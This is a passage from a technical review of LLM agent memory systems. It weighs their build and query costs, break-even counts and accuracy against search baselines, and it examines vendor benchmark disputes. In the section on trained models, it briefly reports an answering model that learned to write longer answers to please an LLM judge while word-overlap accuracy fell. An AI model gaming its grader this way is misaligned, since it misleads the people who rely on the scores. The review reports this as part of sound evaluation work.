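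### When a store pays for itself

Let *B* be the build cost of a store, c_memory the cost of answering one question from it, and c_other the cost of answering one question with an alternative that costs nothing to build. After *N* questions, the memory system has cost *B* + *N* × c_memory and the alternative *N* × c_other. The two are equal at the break-even count:

*N*\* = *B* / (c_other − c_memory)

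This count exists only if c_memory is lower than c_other. If the two are equal, questions recover none of the build cost, and if c_memory is higher, each question adds to the loss.

The results of the invented example depend heavily on which alternative is used for comparison. The table assumes a history of 115,000 tokens, a build cost of $19.20 and Fable 5.2 input prices. It leaves out the output tokens for reading and the cost of first filling the cache with the full history. The last column adds a fixed pipeline that fetches 1,000 tokens of extracted facts in a single lookup.

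| Alternative | Its cost per question | Break-even for the search loop (17.4 cents per question) | Break-even for the fixed pipeline (2.4 cents per question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, no caching | 93.6 cents | 26 questions | 22 questions |
| Full context, already cached | 2.3 cents | Never | Never |
| Vector search | 5.6 cents | Never | 600 questions |

The loop eventually costs less in total than uncached full context, but never less than vector search, because it reads more text per question than vector search does. If a cheaper model, Haiku 5.5, writes the store, the fixed pipeline breaks even with vector search after 8 questions instead of 600, but the loop still never does.

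The fixed pipeline can cost less than vector search only if extracted facts are shorter than raw passages. This is plausible, since Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's Mem0 pipeline retrieved an average of only 1,046 tokens per question. But a developer could also make vector search cheaper by fetching two passages instead of ten, and it's unclear whether that would lose more accuracy than extracting facts.

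Measurements vary widely on how many questions it takes for a memory system to become cheaper than full context. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit put Mem0's break-even point at about ten questions for a history of 100,000 tokens, assuming the history is cached for every question after the first. Without caching, it would be two at the same prices. Mem0 was also much less accurate, scoring 49.0% on LongMemEval compared with 82.4% for full context, and the break-even point doesn't account for that difference. Yang and colleagues argue that efficiency comparisons should hold either cost or quality fixed.

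Peng's test used a LoCoMo conversation similar in size to the invented history, with 419 turns and 152 questions. Building Mem0's store cost more than a whole run with full context. If that run covered all 152 questions, Mem0 would have cost more over the whole test even if reading from the store had been free. Peng tested only one conversation and ran each combination once, so the exact costs could differ in other tests.

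The formula also treats *w*, *r* and the amount of retrieved text as constants, but they often vary. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Total Recall at What Cost?*, tried to predict the input tokens per turn from message size and position in the conversation. On conversations outside the fitted data, their predictions were off by 3% to 5% for full context and by 18% to 69% for three fixed-pipeline systems, because those systems' token use depended on what was happening inside the memory. One of the three consolidates its notes whenever they reach a certain size. The formula is useful for seeing which costs matter, but a developer still needs to measure them on realistic conversations.

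### What a better answer costs

If a memory system costs more per question than vector search, only better answers can justify it. The relevant measure is the cost per additional correct answer. With *a* for the share of questions each system answers correctly, it is

(*B*/*N* + c_memory − c_vector) / (a_memory − a_vector)

Suppose the search loop in the invented example answers five more questions per hundred correctly than vector search. Over 100 questions, each additional correct answer costs $6.20. Over 1,000 questions, the cost falls to $2.75, and it can't go below $2.36 because the loop costs more for every read. That seems far too much for a restaurant recommendation, but it might be cheap for a question about a patient's allergies. If the loop is no more accurate, the measure doesn't apply, because the user pays more and gets no additional correct answers.

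Average cost per correct answer is a different measure, and it can favour a system simply for being cheap. In *Total Recall at What Cost?*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit divided the cost of a 100-turn conversation by accuracy on LoCoMo. Mastra Observational Memory running on gpt-oss-20b had the best ratio, costing 1.0 cent and getting 36% of the questions right. Mem0 on Gemma 4 had a worse ratio, but it got 52% right for 1.9 cents. Most users would probably pay the extra 0.9 cents for the higher accuracy.

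The result also depends on how good the vector search is. He et al. tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 questions from LongMemEval-S. It got 82 right with one round of vector search, 84 with A-MEM and 90 with two rounds of vector search. The two-answer gain over one round could easily be chance. A-MEM also had to build a separate store for each question. Even at 440 write calls per history, the low end of the range in *Agent Memory as Recommendation*, that would be 22,000 write calls per additional correct answer. A-MEM got six fewer answers right than two rounds of vector search, so there was no gain to divide the calls by in that comparison.

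### Money and waiting time

A call can be expensive without making anyone wait. If each of the 800 write calls takes three seconds, they take 40 minutes in total, but a program can run them in the background while the user reads a reply.

Background work can also be cheaper. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a 50% discount on requests that can wait for batch processing, which would cut the build cost from $19.20 to $9.60. For some models, OpenAI discounts eligible background requests by 30% with a two-hour completion window and by 40% with an eight-hour window. But if the user asks for a restaurant before the batch finishes, the store may still list her home as Paris. Batching is also awkward when each write depends on the last, as when a model has to compare a new fact with the current store.

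Writes that the model starts itself often do make the user wait, as when MemGPT changes Paris to Berlin before replying.

The delay from searches is harder to hide. In a loop, the model has to read one set of results before it can write the next query, so the calls run one after another. Suppose a model call takes three seconds and a search takes 0.3 seconds. Three searches and an answer then take 12.9 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for a single vector search and an answer. SOMEM's loop was slower than this hypothetical one. Caching shortens the time spent processing the prompt, but the model still has to generate each query.

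Money and time therefore need to be tracked separately, and *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) is a good example. It logs new input, cached input and output tokens for each question, prices them at the providers' list rates, and also reports the median waiting time.

A developer can move work between writing memories and reading them. He and colleagues point out that a system working ahead of time may have to process more of the history, in more elaborate ways, to cover what people might ask. A system that waits for the question can process only what is relevant, but the user has to wait while it does so. They suggest a compromise in which the system uses a person's past questions to predict what is worth preparing.

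## Accuracy gains reported by the systems' developers

Most published evidence that the extra model calls improve answers comes from the systems' own developers, who choose the tests and usually set up the rival systems too.

An early result came from MemGPT's developers, Packer and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 questions about previous chat sessions. It got 32.1% right when it had only a summary of those sessions, and 92.5% when it could search them through MemGPT. This shows that summaries lose details, but not that the model needed to control the search, because Packer and colleagues did not test a program that fetched the closest messages once.

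Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM on LoCoMo and scored it by word overlap. With GPT-4o-mini, A-MEM scored 45.9 on questions about time, compared with 25.5 for MemGPT and 18.4 for a baseline that put the conversation in the prompt. In the other three categories that later papers use, it led that baseline by 0.1 to 4.3 points. This comparison did not include plain vector search either.

When Chhikara and colleagues reran A-MEM for their paper, it scored about a quarter lower in all four categories than its own paper reported. They don't explain the difference, which may come from settings such as the number of notes fetched. A reader of only one of the two papers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

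### Mem0's 2025 comparison

The Mem0 paper is more useful because it tests both vector search and full context. Chhikara and colleagues tested the methods with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, tried seven passage lengths for vector search, and averaged ten runs of an LLM judge for each method.

| Method | Tokens of history or memories per question | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search, one passage of 256 tokens | 256 | 50.2% |
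| Vector search, two passages of 256 tokens | 512 | 61.0% |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 3,616 | 68.4% |
| Full context | 26,031 | 72.9% |

Mem0 scored six points higher than the best version of vector search and six points lower than full context. Its lead over vector search is hard to interpret because Mem0 gave the answering model more than three times as much text. Retrieving a second passage raised vector search's score by 11 points, but Chhikara and colleagues did not try a third, on the grounds that more than two would cover the whole conversation. That is roughly true of their longest passages, which had 8,192 tokens, but covering a 26,000-token conversation takes about 100 passages of 256 tokens. A more useful comparison for developers would have given vector search seven of these shorter passages, which would roughly match Mem0's 1,764 tokens.

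The paper's cost claim has a similar gap. Mem0 "saves more than 90% token cost" compared with full context, but this counts only the text retrieved for each question. Chhikara and colleagues report that a finished store holds about 7,000 tokens per conversation, or 14,000 with the graph, and that building the graph takes less than a minute, but not how many tokens the model read and wrote to build the store. Counting those tokens could reverse the result on short histories, since Peng found that building Mem0's store cost more than a whole run with full context.

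### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Chhikara and colleagues also tested Zep, a commercial memory service that stores dated facts in a graph. It scored 66.0%, one point below Mem0. They reported that Zep's graph took up more than 600,000 tokens per conversation, over 20 times the length of the conversation. Their searches often failed just after they had loaded the data, but the same searches worked considerably better several hours later. They inferred that Zep was still processing the data in the background, and concluded that it was impractical for real-time use.

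Zep replied in May 2025 that Mem0 had set its product up incorrectly. It said Mem0 had labelled both speakers in each conversation as the user, written dates into the messages instead of using the field Zep provides for them, and run searches one after another instead of in parallel, which made Zep look slow. Zep reported a score of 84% from its own run. Mem0 objected that Zep had counted correct answers to adversarial questions but left those questions out of the total, and calculated a score of 58%. Zep revised its figure to 75%.

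The two companies' published scores for Zep on the same benchmark therefore ranged from 58% to 84%. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* now lists Zep at 80.3%, and at up to 83% in another configuration, at least 14 points above the score in Mem0's 2025 paper. Zep may have improved in the meantime, so the newer scores don't show which company was right. But a one-point lead over a rival means little when the choice of settings can change the rival's score by ten points or more.

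### Mem0's newest figures

Mem0 claims much higher scores for its April 2026 algorithm. It reports 92.5 on LoCoMo, using an average of 6,956 tokens per question, and 94.4 on LongMemEval, using an average of 6,787. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, it reports 64.1 with 1 million tokens of history and 48.6 with 10 million.

The token figures count only what each retrieval returns, so they leave out the tokens used to write memories. They are about four times the 1,764 tokens in the 2025 paper. On LoCoMo, Mem0 now retrieves text equal in length to about a quarter of the conversation for every question, and some of the improvement may come from the model reading more text. At the Claude Fable 5.2 price, 6,956 input tokens cost 5.6 cents, the same as the vector search in the earlier cost example, so Mem0 would probably never save enough over that search to cover the cost of building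 its memory.

Mem0 doesn't name the answering model or the judge beside these scores, although it has published its evaluation code. The company itself says that a score is not reproducible if the judge is undisclosed, and that "a number without a stated method is a claim, not a result." The reasons it gives for differences between scores include the judge's leniency, the number of memories fetched, and whether the token count covers writing memories. In its table of competitors, the score for OpenAI's memory, 52.9, comes from Mem0's earlier test of ChatGPT's saved memories, and the entry still carries an editing note to "confirm sourcing before publishing".

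### How training gives credit to an early write

All of these systems use a prompt to specify what the model should store, and the model doesn't learn from its poor choices. Reinforcement learning can train it to choose better, but the value of a write isn't visible until someone asks a question that depends on it, possibly hundreds of steps later. People also can't practically label every write as good or bad in advance.

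Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a model to choose among Mem0's four operations. In each training step, the model receives a new fact and the related entries in the store, then picks an operation. A second model, which stays fixed during this training, immediately answers a question from the resulting store. The first model earns a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise.

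In one LoCoMo conversation, Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained model treated the second adoption as a contradiction, so it deleted the entry for Buddy and added one for Scout. The trained model updated the existing entry to mention both dogs. Yan and colleagues still have a program call the model at every turn, so Memory-R1 is a fixed pipeline in which training affects what the model writes but not when.

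AgeMem, which is agentic in the strict sense, learns from whole episodes. Yu and colleagues divide each training episode into three stages:

1. The model sees facts in casual conversation and may store them. It does not yet know what the question will be.
2. The program clears the prompt but keeps the store, and then sends irrelevant messages, which the model should learn to filter out.
3. The model receives the question. Because the program cleared the prompt, the model can use the facts from the first stage only if it stored them and retrieves them now.

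The model attempts each task eight times. If an attempt earns a total reward *r*, the training algorithm compares it with the other attempts at the same task:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so *A* is about +1.62 for each success and −0.54 for each failure. The algorithm assigns each attempt's value to all of its steps, including the first write, and makes steps with positive values more likely.

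This assigns credit crudely, because a useless note in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the fact that made the attempt succeed. Over many attempts, useful notes should appear more often in the successful ones. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

Yu and colleagues therefore add rewards for good memory use, such as storing facts that a language model rates as useful. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA to 54.4, from 50.9 when only the answer was rewarded. With Qwen3-4B, the quality of the stored memories, as rated by a language model, rose from 0.415 to 0.605, but the answer score rose only from 54.6 to 55.5.

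*MemRetriever* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) avoids the problem of delayed value by training a model only to search. The model receives a reward for the new relevant evidence each search finds, minus a small penalty for each query. It can also discard evidence, losing 0.6 for each needed fact it throws away and gaining 0.1 for each redundant item it removes safely, up to 0.3. When it stops, it receives a final reward based on how well GPT-4.1-mini answers from the remaining evidence. These rewards require training data with the relevant evidence already marked.

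### What the trained models gained

The table compares each system before and after reinforcement learning. The "before" versions of Memory-R1 and MemRetriever had already learned from examples written by a stronger model. AgeMem's scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the other systems' scores are the shares of answers that an LLM judge accepted.

| System and trained model | Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After | One vector search |
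|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeMem, Qwen2.5-7B | Five tasks | 33.4 | 42.0 | Not tested |
| AgeMem, Qwen3-4B | Five tasks | 45.6 | 54.3 | Not tested |
| Memory-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | LoCoMo | 58.8 | 62.7 | 13.6 |
| Memory-R1, Qwen2.5-7B | LoCoMo | 61.1 | 61.5 | 12.2 |
| MemRetriever, Qwen3-4B | LoCoMo | 78.5 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| MemRetriever, Qwen3-4B | LongMemEval | 76.6 | 81.9 | 77.2 |

AgeMem's gains are substantial and carry over to new kinds of task. Yu and colleagues trained it only on HotpotQA, but their average also covers household tasks, science experiments, planning puzzles and grid navigation.

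The scores before training may be more informative. With Qwen2.5-7B, untrained AgeMem scored higher than the no-memory baseline (28.1) but lower than all four rival memory systems (34.2 to 37.1). With Qwen3-4B, it roughly tied with the best of them, A-MEM. So giving a small model control over its memory was no better than existing designs until the model was trained to use it. A much larger model might not need the training.

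Yu and colleagues also gave LangMem, A-MEM and Mem0 the same reinforcement learning and prompt-management tools as AgeMem. Their averages on three of the benchmarks rose to between 40.7 and 41.7, compared with 43.7 for AgeMem. AgeMem's design therefore accounts for two to three points, and most of its lead over the untrained versions of the other systems probably comes from the training and the prompt tools.

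Memory-R1 scored 62.7 against Mem0's 45.7 with Llama-3.1-8B, and 61.5 against 53.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. But Yan and colleagues also trained the answering model to pick out the relevant entries from 60 retrieved memories. With an untrained answering model, the Llama score fell to 47.8, only two points above Mem0. This suggests that training the system to use its memories improved accuracy much more than training it to write them. Training the Qwen model to imitate GPT-5 worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning.

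The vector-search scores in that paper are too low to be a useful baseline. Mem0 scored about 21 points lower there, with Llama-3.1-8B, than in its own test with GPT-4o-mini, but vector search scored 47 points lower. The smaller model can't plausibly account for all of that drop, and Yan and colleagues don't comment on it.

In their experiments, a developer could also report either of two versions as the better one, depending on the measure. When they rewarded the answering model for satisfying an LLM judge instead of matching the reference exactly, the judge's score rose from 57.5 to 63.6, but the word-overlap score fell from 41.1 to 33.7. The model had learned to write longer answers, such as a full sentence of explanation where "Yes" would do.

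MemRetriever has the most credible baseline of the three, a single embedding search that uses the same memory store and the same model to write the answers. After training, MemRetriever scored 2.5 points above that baseline on LoCoMo and 4.7 points above it on LongMemEval, but it may take up to six search turns before the answer call. The baseline fetched only five memories, though, and trying more would have taken much less compute.

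Jiang and colleagues report that MemRetriever used 673 tokens per LoCoMo question, against 761 for the single search. That figure seems to cover only the evidence passed to the answering model, not the search turns. On LongMemEval, MemRetriever used more tokens even by this count, 662 against 472.

Larger models scored higher in the same loop without this training. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 84.7 on LoCoMo and 83.4 on LongMemEval. The case for training a 4-billion-parameter model is that it comes within two points of a much larger one, presumably at a lower price per call.

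The papers only partly report what training costs. Yu and colleagues used eight RTX 4090 graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, but they don't say for how long. Yan and colleagues used Nvidia H100 processors and needed only 152 training questions. MemRetriever learned from 3,000 worked examples by GPT-4.1-mini and then from 4,000 tasks, with four attempts at each. Most of the 16,000 attempts in one pass should end with GPT-4.1-mini writing an answer, which is used to calculate the reward. A company could spread the cost of training over all its users, but it would probably have to pay again whenever it switched to a new model.

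### Learning without a language model

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MEMCON, which places a small controller between an agent and an existing store of the agent's past attempts. The controller learns to manage memory without training a language model or calling one to make decisions. It describes the situation by a few coarse categories, such as the type of goal, how far the agent has got, whether the agent has just repeated an action, and how many memories the store holds. It then looks up that situation in a table that keeps a running score for each of nine actions. These include fetching one, two or three past examples, reusing the plan from an earlier success, merging or deleting entries, and doing nothing.

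The controller picks the action with the highest score, plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried in that situation. At the end of a task, it calculates a reward of 1 for success or −0.5 for failure, plus up to 0.3 for finishing quickly. The last choice gets the full reward, and each earlier choice gets 90% as much as the one after it, so a choice made five decisions before the last gets 59%. The table improves while the agent works, and choosing an action requires no model call. Under the strict definition, this isn't agentic memory, because the decisions come from the table.

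In the main comparison, MEMCON runs on top of G-Memory, a graph-based store that normally uses fixed search settings. With GPT-4.1-mini, MEMCON raised the average success rate over six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points, depending on which of three agent programs ran it, and used 10.9% to 24.1% fewer input tokens.

| Memory, with GPT-4.1-mini | Average success rate | Average input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
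| None | 33.5% to 35.4% | 29,000 to 31,000 |
| Vector search over past attempts | 37.9% to 39.4% | 39,000 to 42,000 |
| G-Memory | 39.0% to 40.8% | 40,000 to 41,000 |
| G-Memory with MEMCON | 42.6% to 43.7% | 30,000 to 36,000 |

Each score in the main comparison comes from a single run, and some of the differences are tiny. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools, a gain of 1.2 points is two more correct answers. The largest token saving comes mostly from one benchmark of planning puzzles, where usage fell from 154,000 to 111,000 tokens per task, about three quarters of the tokens saved across the six benchmarks.

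The advantage of G-Memory's more elaborate store over vector search seems to shrink with a newer model. With GPT-6 Luna, G-Memory averaged 60.9%, 65.1% and 59.9% in the three agent programs, while vector search averaged 61.0%, 65.6% and 63.7%. MEMCON still led clearly, at 69.3% to 71.0%.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their table with a language model that controlled the same store in the style of MemGPT. ALFWorld is a set of 134 simulated household tasks. Fixed settings succeeded on 59.7% of them, the language model on 63.4% and MEMCON on 67.9%. The language model needed an extra call and used 58,000 input tokens, while MEMCON used 39,000 and fixed settings used 45,000. On GAIA, the language model did slightly worse than fixed settings. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a language model should make these decisions, but MEMCON's developers built the MemGPT-style controller,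 and MemGPT's developers might have built a better one.

Maintenance, like writing, takes time to improve results. Over a stream of 400 tasks, MEMCON scored one point lower on the first 100 when it could merge and delete entries than when it could not. On the last 100 it scored eight points higher, at 64% against 56%. A short benchmark would not have shown this benefit. The saving in model calls applies only to choosing the action, since some stores call a language model to merge entries.

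The controller also works with simpler stores. Adding it to vector search over past attempts raised success on ALFWorld from 55.2% to 59.7%, the same rate that G-Memory achieved using a graph with fixed settings.

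## Independent comparisons with vector search

Several groups have retested memory systems built by others. Most found that searching the raw history is about as accurate as using memories written by a language model, and takes far fewer model calls. The largest retest, *Memory Tax* (He et al.), compared eleven open-source memory systems with direct search on three benchmarks, using three language models. The study isn't entirely independent, because four of its authors also helped develop PlugMem, one of the eleven systems.

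### How the test worked

Nine of the systems, including A-MEM, follow hand-designed pipelines. The other two, Mem-T and Memory-R2, use small models trained by reinforcement learning to write, update and search the store. The study did not include Letta, AgeMem or Anthropic's memory tool, so it mostly tests whether having a language model write memories is worthwhile, and provides little evidence about letting the model decide when to write.

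On LongMemEval-S, GPT-5.6 Luna answered only a sample of 100 questions, to limit the cost. The other two language models were Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B. The study also used 934 of PersonaMem-v2's multiple-choice questions, which are about preferences that simulated users reveal only indirectly. It used 1,557 of the questions in MINT-Eval, which tests whether a system can keep track of many similar facts as they change, in material such as dialogues, code changes and Wikipedia revisions. All systems used the same answering prompts, embedding model and judge.

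The search baseline is stronger than plain vector search. A program merges short messages into passages of about 1,024 characters and puts the date at the top of each. A keyword search and an embedding search then each return a list of candidate passages. A reranker, a small model that scores how well a passage fits the question, keeps about half of the candidates, and the language model answers in a single call.

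In the two-round version, the language model first checks whether the retrieved passages are enough. If they aren't, it writes a follow-up query, and the program searches the passages it has not yet retrieved. The model then answers from both sets, so each question takes two calls. The model has a small part of the freedom that defines agentic memory, since it decides whether to search again and what to search for. But it can search again only once, and no language model wrote any of the store's contents.

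Memory systems store entries of very different sizes, so ten entries might be ten sentences or ten long summaries. He and colleagues therefore adjusted how many entries each system fetched, so that the model received at least roughly as large a share of the store as in one-round search. The stores also differ in total size, so similar shares can be very different amounts of text. On LongMemEval with Luna, one-round search retrieved 1.9% of the raw history, which averaged 122,500 tokens, and LightMem retrieved 3.5% of its store, which averaged 9,670. The model therefore received about 2,300 tokens from one-round search and 340 from LightMem. LightMem might have scored higher if it had retrieved as much text as one-round search.

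### Accuracy and calls

On the 100 LongMemEval questions that Luna answered, two-round search got the most right.

| Method | Correct answers out of 100 | Model calls | Tokens to build and maintain the stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round search | 90 | 200 | 0 |
| A-MEM | 84 | 98,400 | 174 million |
| SimpleMem | 84 | 6,980 | 39 million |
| One-round search | 82 | 100 | 0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81 | 118,500 | 80 million |
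| MemoryOS | 80 | 104,100 | 71 million |
| Memory-R2 | 79 | 35,300 | 168 million |
| MemOS | 78 | 25,200 | 59 million |
| Mem-T | 78 | 114,200 | 232 million |
| LightMem | 77 | 2,670 | 5 million |
| MAGMA | 76 | 98,500 | 80 million |
| PlugMem | 70 | 49,600 | 39 million |
| OpenViking | 63 | 10,900 | 72 million |

A-MEM made about 98,300 more calls than one-round search and got two more questions right. That is about 49,000 extra calls per additional correct answer, if the difference isn't chance. LightMem made the fewest calls of the memory systems, but it still made 27 times as many as one-round search and got five fewer questions right.

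Two-round search led by six answers, which is also a small margin for a sample of 100, but it came first on the full 500 questions too. With Qwen3.6-27B, it scored 81.4%, compared with 79.4% for A-MEM, the best memory system. With Qwen3.5-4B, it scored 72.2%, and the best memory system was Mem-T at 71.0%.

Memory systems make the most model calls per question on benchmarks like LongMemEval, which has only one question per history. PersonaMem-v2 has about 23. On PersonaMem-v2 with Qwen3.6-27B, A-MEM made 79,000 calls and one-round search made 930, a ratio of 85, compared with nearly 1,000 on LongMemEval. A-MEM scored 48.4%, compared with 46.8% for one round of search and 48.7% for two. MemOS scored highest, at 50.2%, and made eleven times as many calls as two-round search.

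The study compares eleven memory systems with each version of search on three benchmarks, using three models, for a total of 99 comparisons per version. The memory system scored higher than one-round search in 22 comparisons and higher than two-round search in nine.

### Questions that memory rescued

He et al. call the questions that a memory system answers correctly and one-round search gets wrong the "memory benefit", and the questions that search gets right and the memory system gets wrong the "memory tax". (Peng's *MemoryTax* uses the latter phrase in another sense.) A system's accuracy is therefore the accuracy of search, plus the benefit, minus the tax. With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval, search scored 77.6% and SimpleMem 73.6%. SimpleMem's tax was 12.0% of the questions, so its benefit must have been 8.0%.

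Any two methods will disagree on some questions by chance, so the tax probably overstates how much memory hurts, and the benefit probably overstates how much it helps. The difference between the tax and the benefit doesn't have this problem.

The memory systems beat search most clearly on MINT-Eval with Luna. Mem-T scored 38.4% and PlugMem 37.8%, compared with 34.5% for two-round search and 29.9% for one-round search. Putting the full history in the prompt scored slightly higher than all of these, at 39.7%.

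The study gives costs on MINT-Eval only for Qwen3.5-4B. With that model, Mem-T made 118,200 calls and two-round search made 3,110. Mem-T also used about 55,600 tokens to answer each question, compared with 12,200 for two-round search, so part of its lead with Luna may come from reading more. Reading more doesn't explain PlugMem's advantage, since it used only about 5,900 tokens per question. But that advantage depended on the model, and with Qwen3.5-4B PlugMem scored below both versions of search.

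He and colleagues also looked at individual questions that were answered correctly only with memory. Some depended on facts scattered across sessions, such as one that asks for the average age of the user, their parents and their grandparents. PlugMem's note had collected all five ages from three sessions, which gave the right answer of 59.6, while one-round search found only some of the ages.

Other questions involved relative dates. In one message, a user said they had fixed a fence three weeks ago, and in another that they had last trimmed their goats' hooves about two weeks ago. SimpleMem's entries tied both remarks to the same date, which let the model place the fence repair first. Raw search retrieved the fence message, but the model still got the order wrong.

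Memory also helped when users asked the assistant to forget something. One user asked it to forget their interest in science documentaries. Raw search retrieved this request along with an old reply recommending *Cosmos*, and the model recommended *Cosmos* again. With MAGMA, which had stored a note that the user did not want such recommendations, the model suggested a comedy.

The same mechanisms caused errors elsewhere. When another user asked the assistant to forget that they collected antique maps, MAGMA's entries repeated the fact, and the model recommended antique maps for the user's collection. PlugMem recorded a festival from three weeks earlier as six weeks earlier because it counted the three weeks twice. Because these examples were selected, they show how memory can help or hurt but not how often it does either.

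### Where the evidence goes missing

Some evidence is lost when a model writes the memory. Annotators compared 500 messages from the three benchmarks with the corresponding entries in each store. MemoryOS preserved 98.4% of the messages in full, PlugMem 79.6% and Memory-R2 72.6%. In one LongMemEval history, the user says that a laptop backpack arrived on January 20. SimpleMem's entry says that the user started using it on that date, so the entry can't be used to work out how long the delivery took.

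Other evidence stays in memory but becomes harder to find. To rule out search failures, He and colleagues gave the answering model exactly the entries it needed. With those entries, MAGMA and LightMem did nearly as well as with the original messages, and far better than with their own searches. In individual cases, He and colleagues found facts split across several entries, surrounded by unrelated text, or reworded so that they no longer resembled the question.

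Written memories can also make a system more sensitive to a change of model. He and colleagues built stores with each of the three language models and had all three answer questions from each store. For many systems, switching to a weaker answering model lowered accuracy more than it did for raw search. This could matter for an assistant that runs for years, because its developer will probably replace the model several times.

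If the losses come from discarding or hiding the original text, restoring access to it should help. He and colleagues tested this by searching the raw history alongside the memory store and reranking the two sets of results together. The scores below are for Qwen3.6-27B.

| System | LongMemEval, memory only | LongMemEval, with raw history | PersonaMem-v2, memory only | PersonaMem-v2, with raw history |
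|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 73.6% | 82.8% | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| MemoryOS | 73.4% | 76.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Mem-T | 75.0% | 80.0% | 42.1% | 49.0% |

All three systems improved on both benchmarks, and on PersonaMem-v2 all three scored above two-round search, which got 48.7%. This is the study's best evidence for having a model write memories, but only as a supplement to the raw text. It also takes many model calls. MemoryOS scored about four points higher than two-round search, but it had made 84,600 calls on that benchmark before the change, compared with 1,870 for two-round search.

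Two other studies also found that replacing raw text is risky. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a search over raw passages, then indexed extracted facts instead. The score on MemoryAgentBench, a collection of long-memory tests, fell from 48.3% to 28.7%. The largest drop was on tasks where the model has to learn from examples in the history, presumably because extraction breaks up the examples.

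*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple system called BRIDGE, which summarises each block of conversation with one model call and keeps the original text. When the answering model received only the summaries, its accuracy on LongMemEval questions about what the assistant had said fell by 30 points.

Letting a model revise its memories may not help much. Bao and colleagues checked 33,902 decisions that Mem0's four-operation pipeline made on LoCoMo, and only 4.4% were updates or deletions. Many of the proposed updates were duplicates or malformed. When they disabled both operations, leaving Mem0 able only to add facts or do nothing, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. The gain is small, but it is consistent with Mem0's decision in 2026 to stop updating and deleting.

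### How much depends on the baseline

How memory systems compare with search depends on the quality of the search. In He and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval, vector search without keywords or a reranker scored 72.6%, and nine of the eleven memory systems beat it. Only three beat one round of search with keywords and a reranker, which scored 77.6%, and none beat two rounds. A developer who compared a new system only with plain vector search could accurately report an improvement that a reranker would have provided without extra language-model calls.

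He and colleagues reviewed the papers behind the systems they tested and several other well-known systems, and found only three that reported a search baseline. That count misses at least one, since Chhikara and colleagues compared Mem0 with vector search, though without a reranker.

The choice of embedding model can matter as much. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) tested Mem0 on 88 LongMemEval questions with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 got 72.7% right, which was about 11 points better than vector search with MiniLM, a small free embedding model (61.4%), but about one point worse than the same search with an OpenAI embedding model (73.9%).

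Wang reports that Mem0 needed more than 1,000 calls and about two hours to process each history. The number of language-model calls may have been much lower, because the count seems to include embedding calls and Wang describes one extraction call for each of about 50 sessions. The test covered only two of the six question types and left out questions about time and changing facts, where extraction seems most likely to help.

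Wang also had the model keep its own notes, which it revised after each session within a limit of 4,096 tokens. This took about 250 calls per history and scored 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for MiniLM search. The real gap is probably larger, because Wang tested the notes on only the first 100 questions, 70 of which were of a fairly easy type, but tested search on all 500. On those 70 questions, the notes scored 58.6% and search 75.7%. The program controlled when the model revised its notes, so this was a fixed pipeline.

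Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Back to Basics*, though they were also promoting their own system, Nano-Memory. Plain embedding search scored 15.8 for word overlap on LoCoMo, compared with 14.7 for A-MEM and 15.0 for HippoRAG 2. But MemGAS, which stores the history at several levels of detail, scored 17.7, and Nano-Memory scored 22.7. Nano-Memory ranks each past session by its best-matching exchange, then uses one model call per question to remove irrelevant text. The ranking method alone, which needs no language model, raised the score of plain search to 19.6.

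The results differed on another benchmark, Long-MT-Bench+, where an LLM judge accepted 67.7% of MemGAS's answers, 65.7% of A-MEM's, 64.2% of Nano-Memory's and 63.5% of those from plain search. Nano-Memory still scored highest on word overlap.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the strongest contrary results in *Harness the Memory*. They tested LightRAG, in which a model extracts people, things and relationships into a graph, and a program searches both the graph and the original passages. LightRAG beat embedding search with all three language models, by 9 to 15 points on LoCoMo and by 6 to 15 points on a version of LongMemEval. It also beat full context on LoCoMo. LightRAG took 11 to 36 times as long per question as embedding search.

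The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because He and colleagues did not test LightRAG. LightRAG may have done well because it keeps the raw passages, which also helped the systems in the test that restored the raw history. The baseline may also have been weak. On LoCoMo it fetched only ten individual messages, without keyword search or a reranker, and Huang and colleagues did not match the amount of text that each method retrieved. Huang and colleagues also varied the number of entries fetched for four methods, including embedding search, and all four worked better with 20 entries than with one. A useful test would compare LightRAG with search that uses two rounds and a reranker.

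The studies agree more closely about A-MEM, which never beat vector search by much. It scored lower than vector search in five of Huang and colleagues' six comparisons on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. In He and colleagues' tests on LongMemEval, it beat one-round search by 0.2 to 2 points.

None of these comparisons includes an agentic system like Letta. Huang and colleagues did run MemGPT on LoCoMo and counted 2,739 extra model calls for 1,986 questions, fewer than Mem0's 8,984. But they left MemGPT out of the accuracy comparison because its distinguishing feature is how it controls memory, and their study varied only how memory is stored.

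### Whether the memory systems had a fair chance

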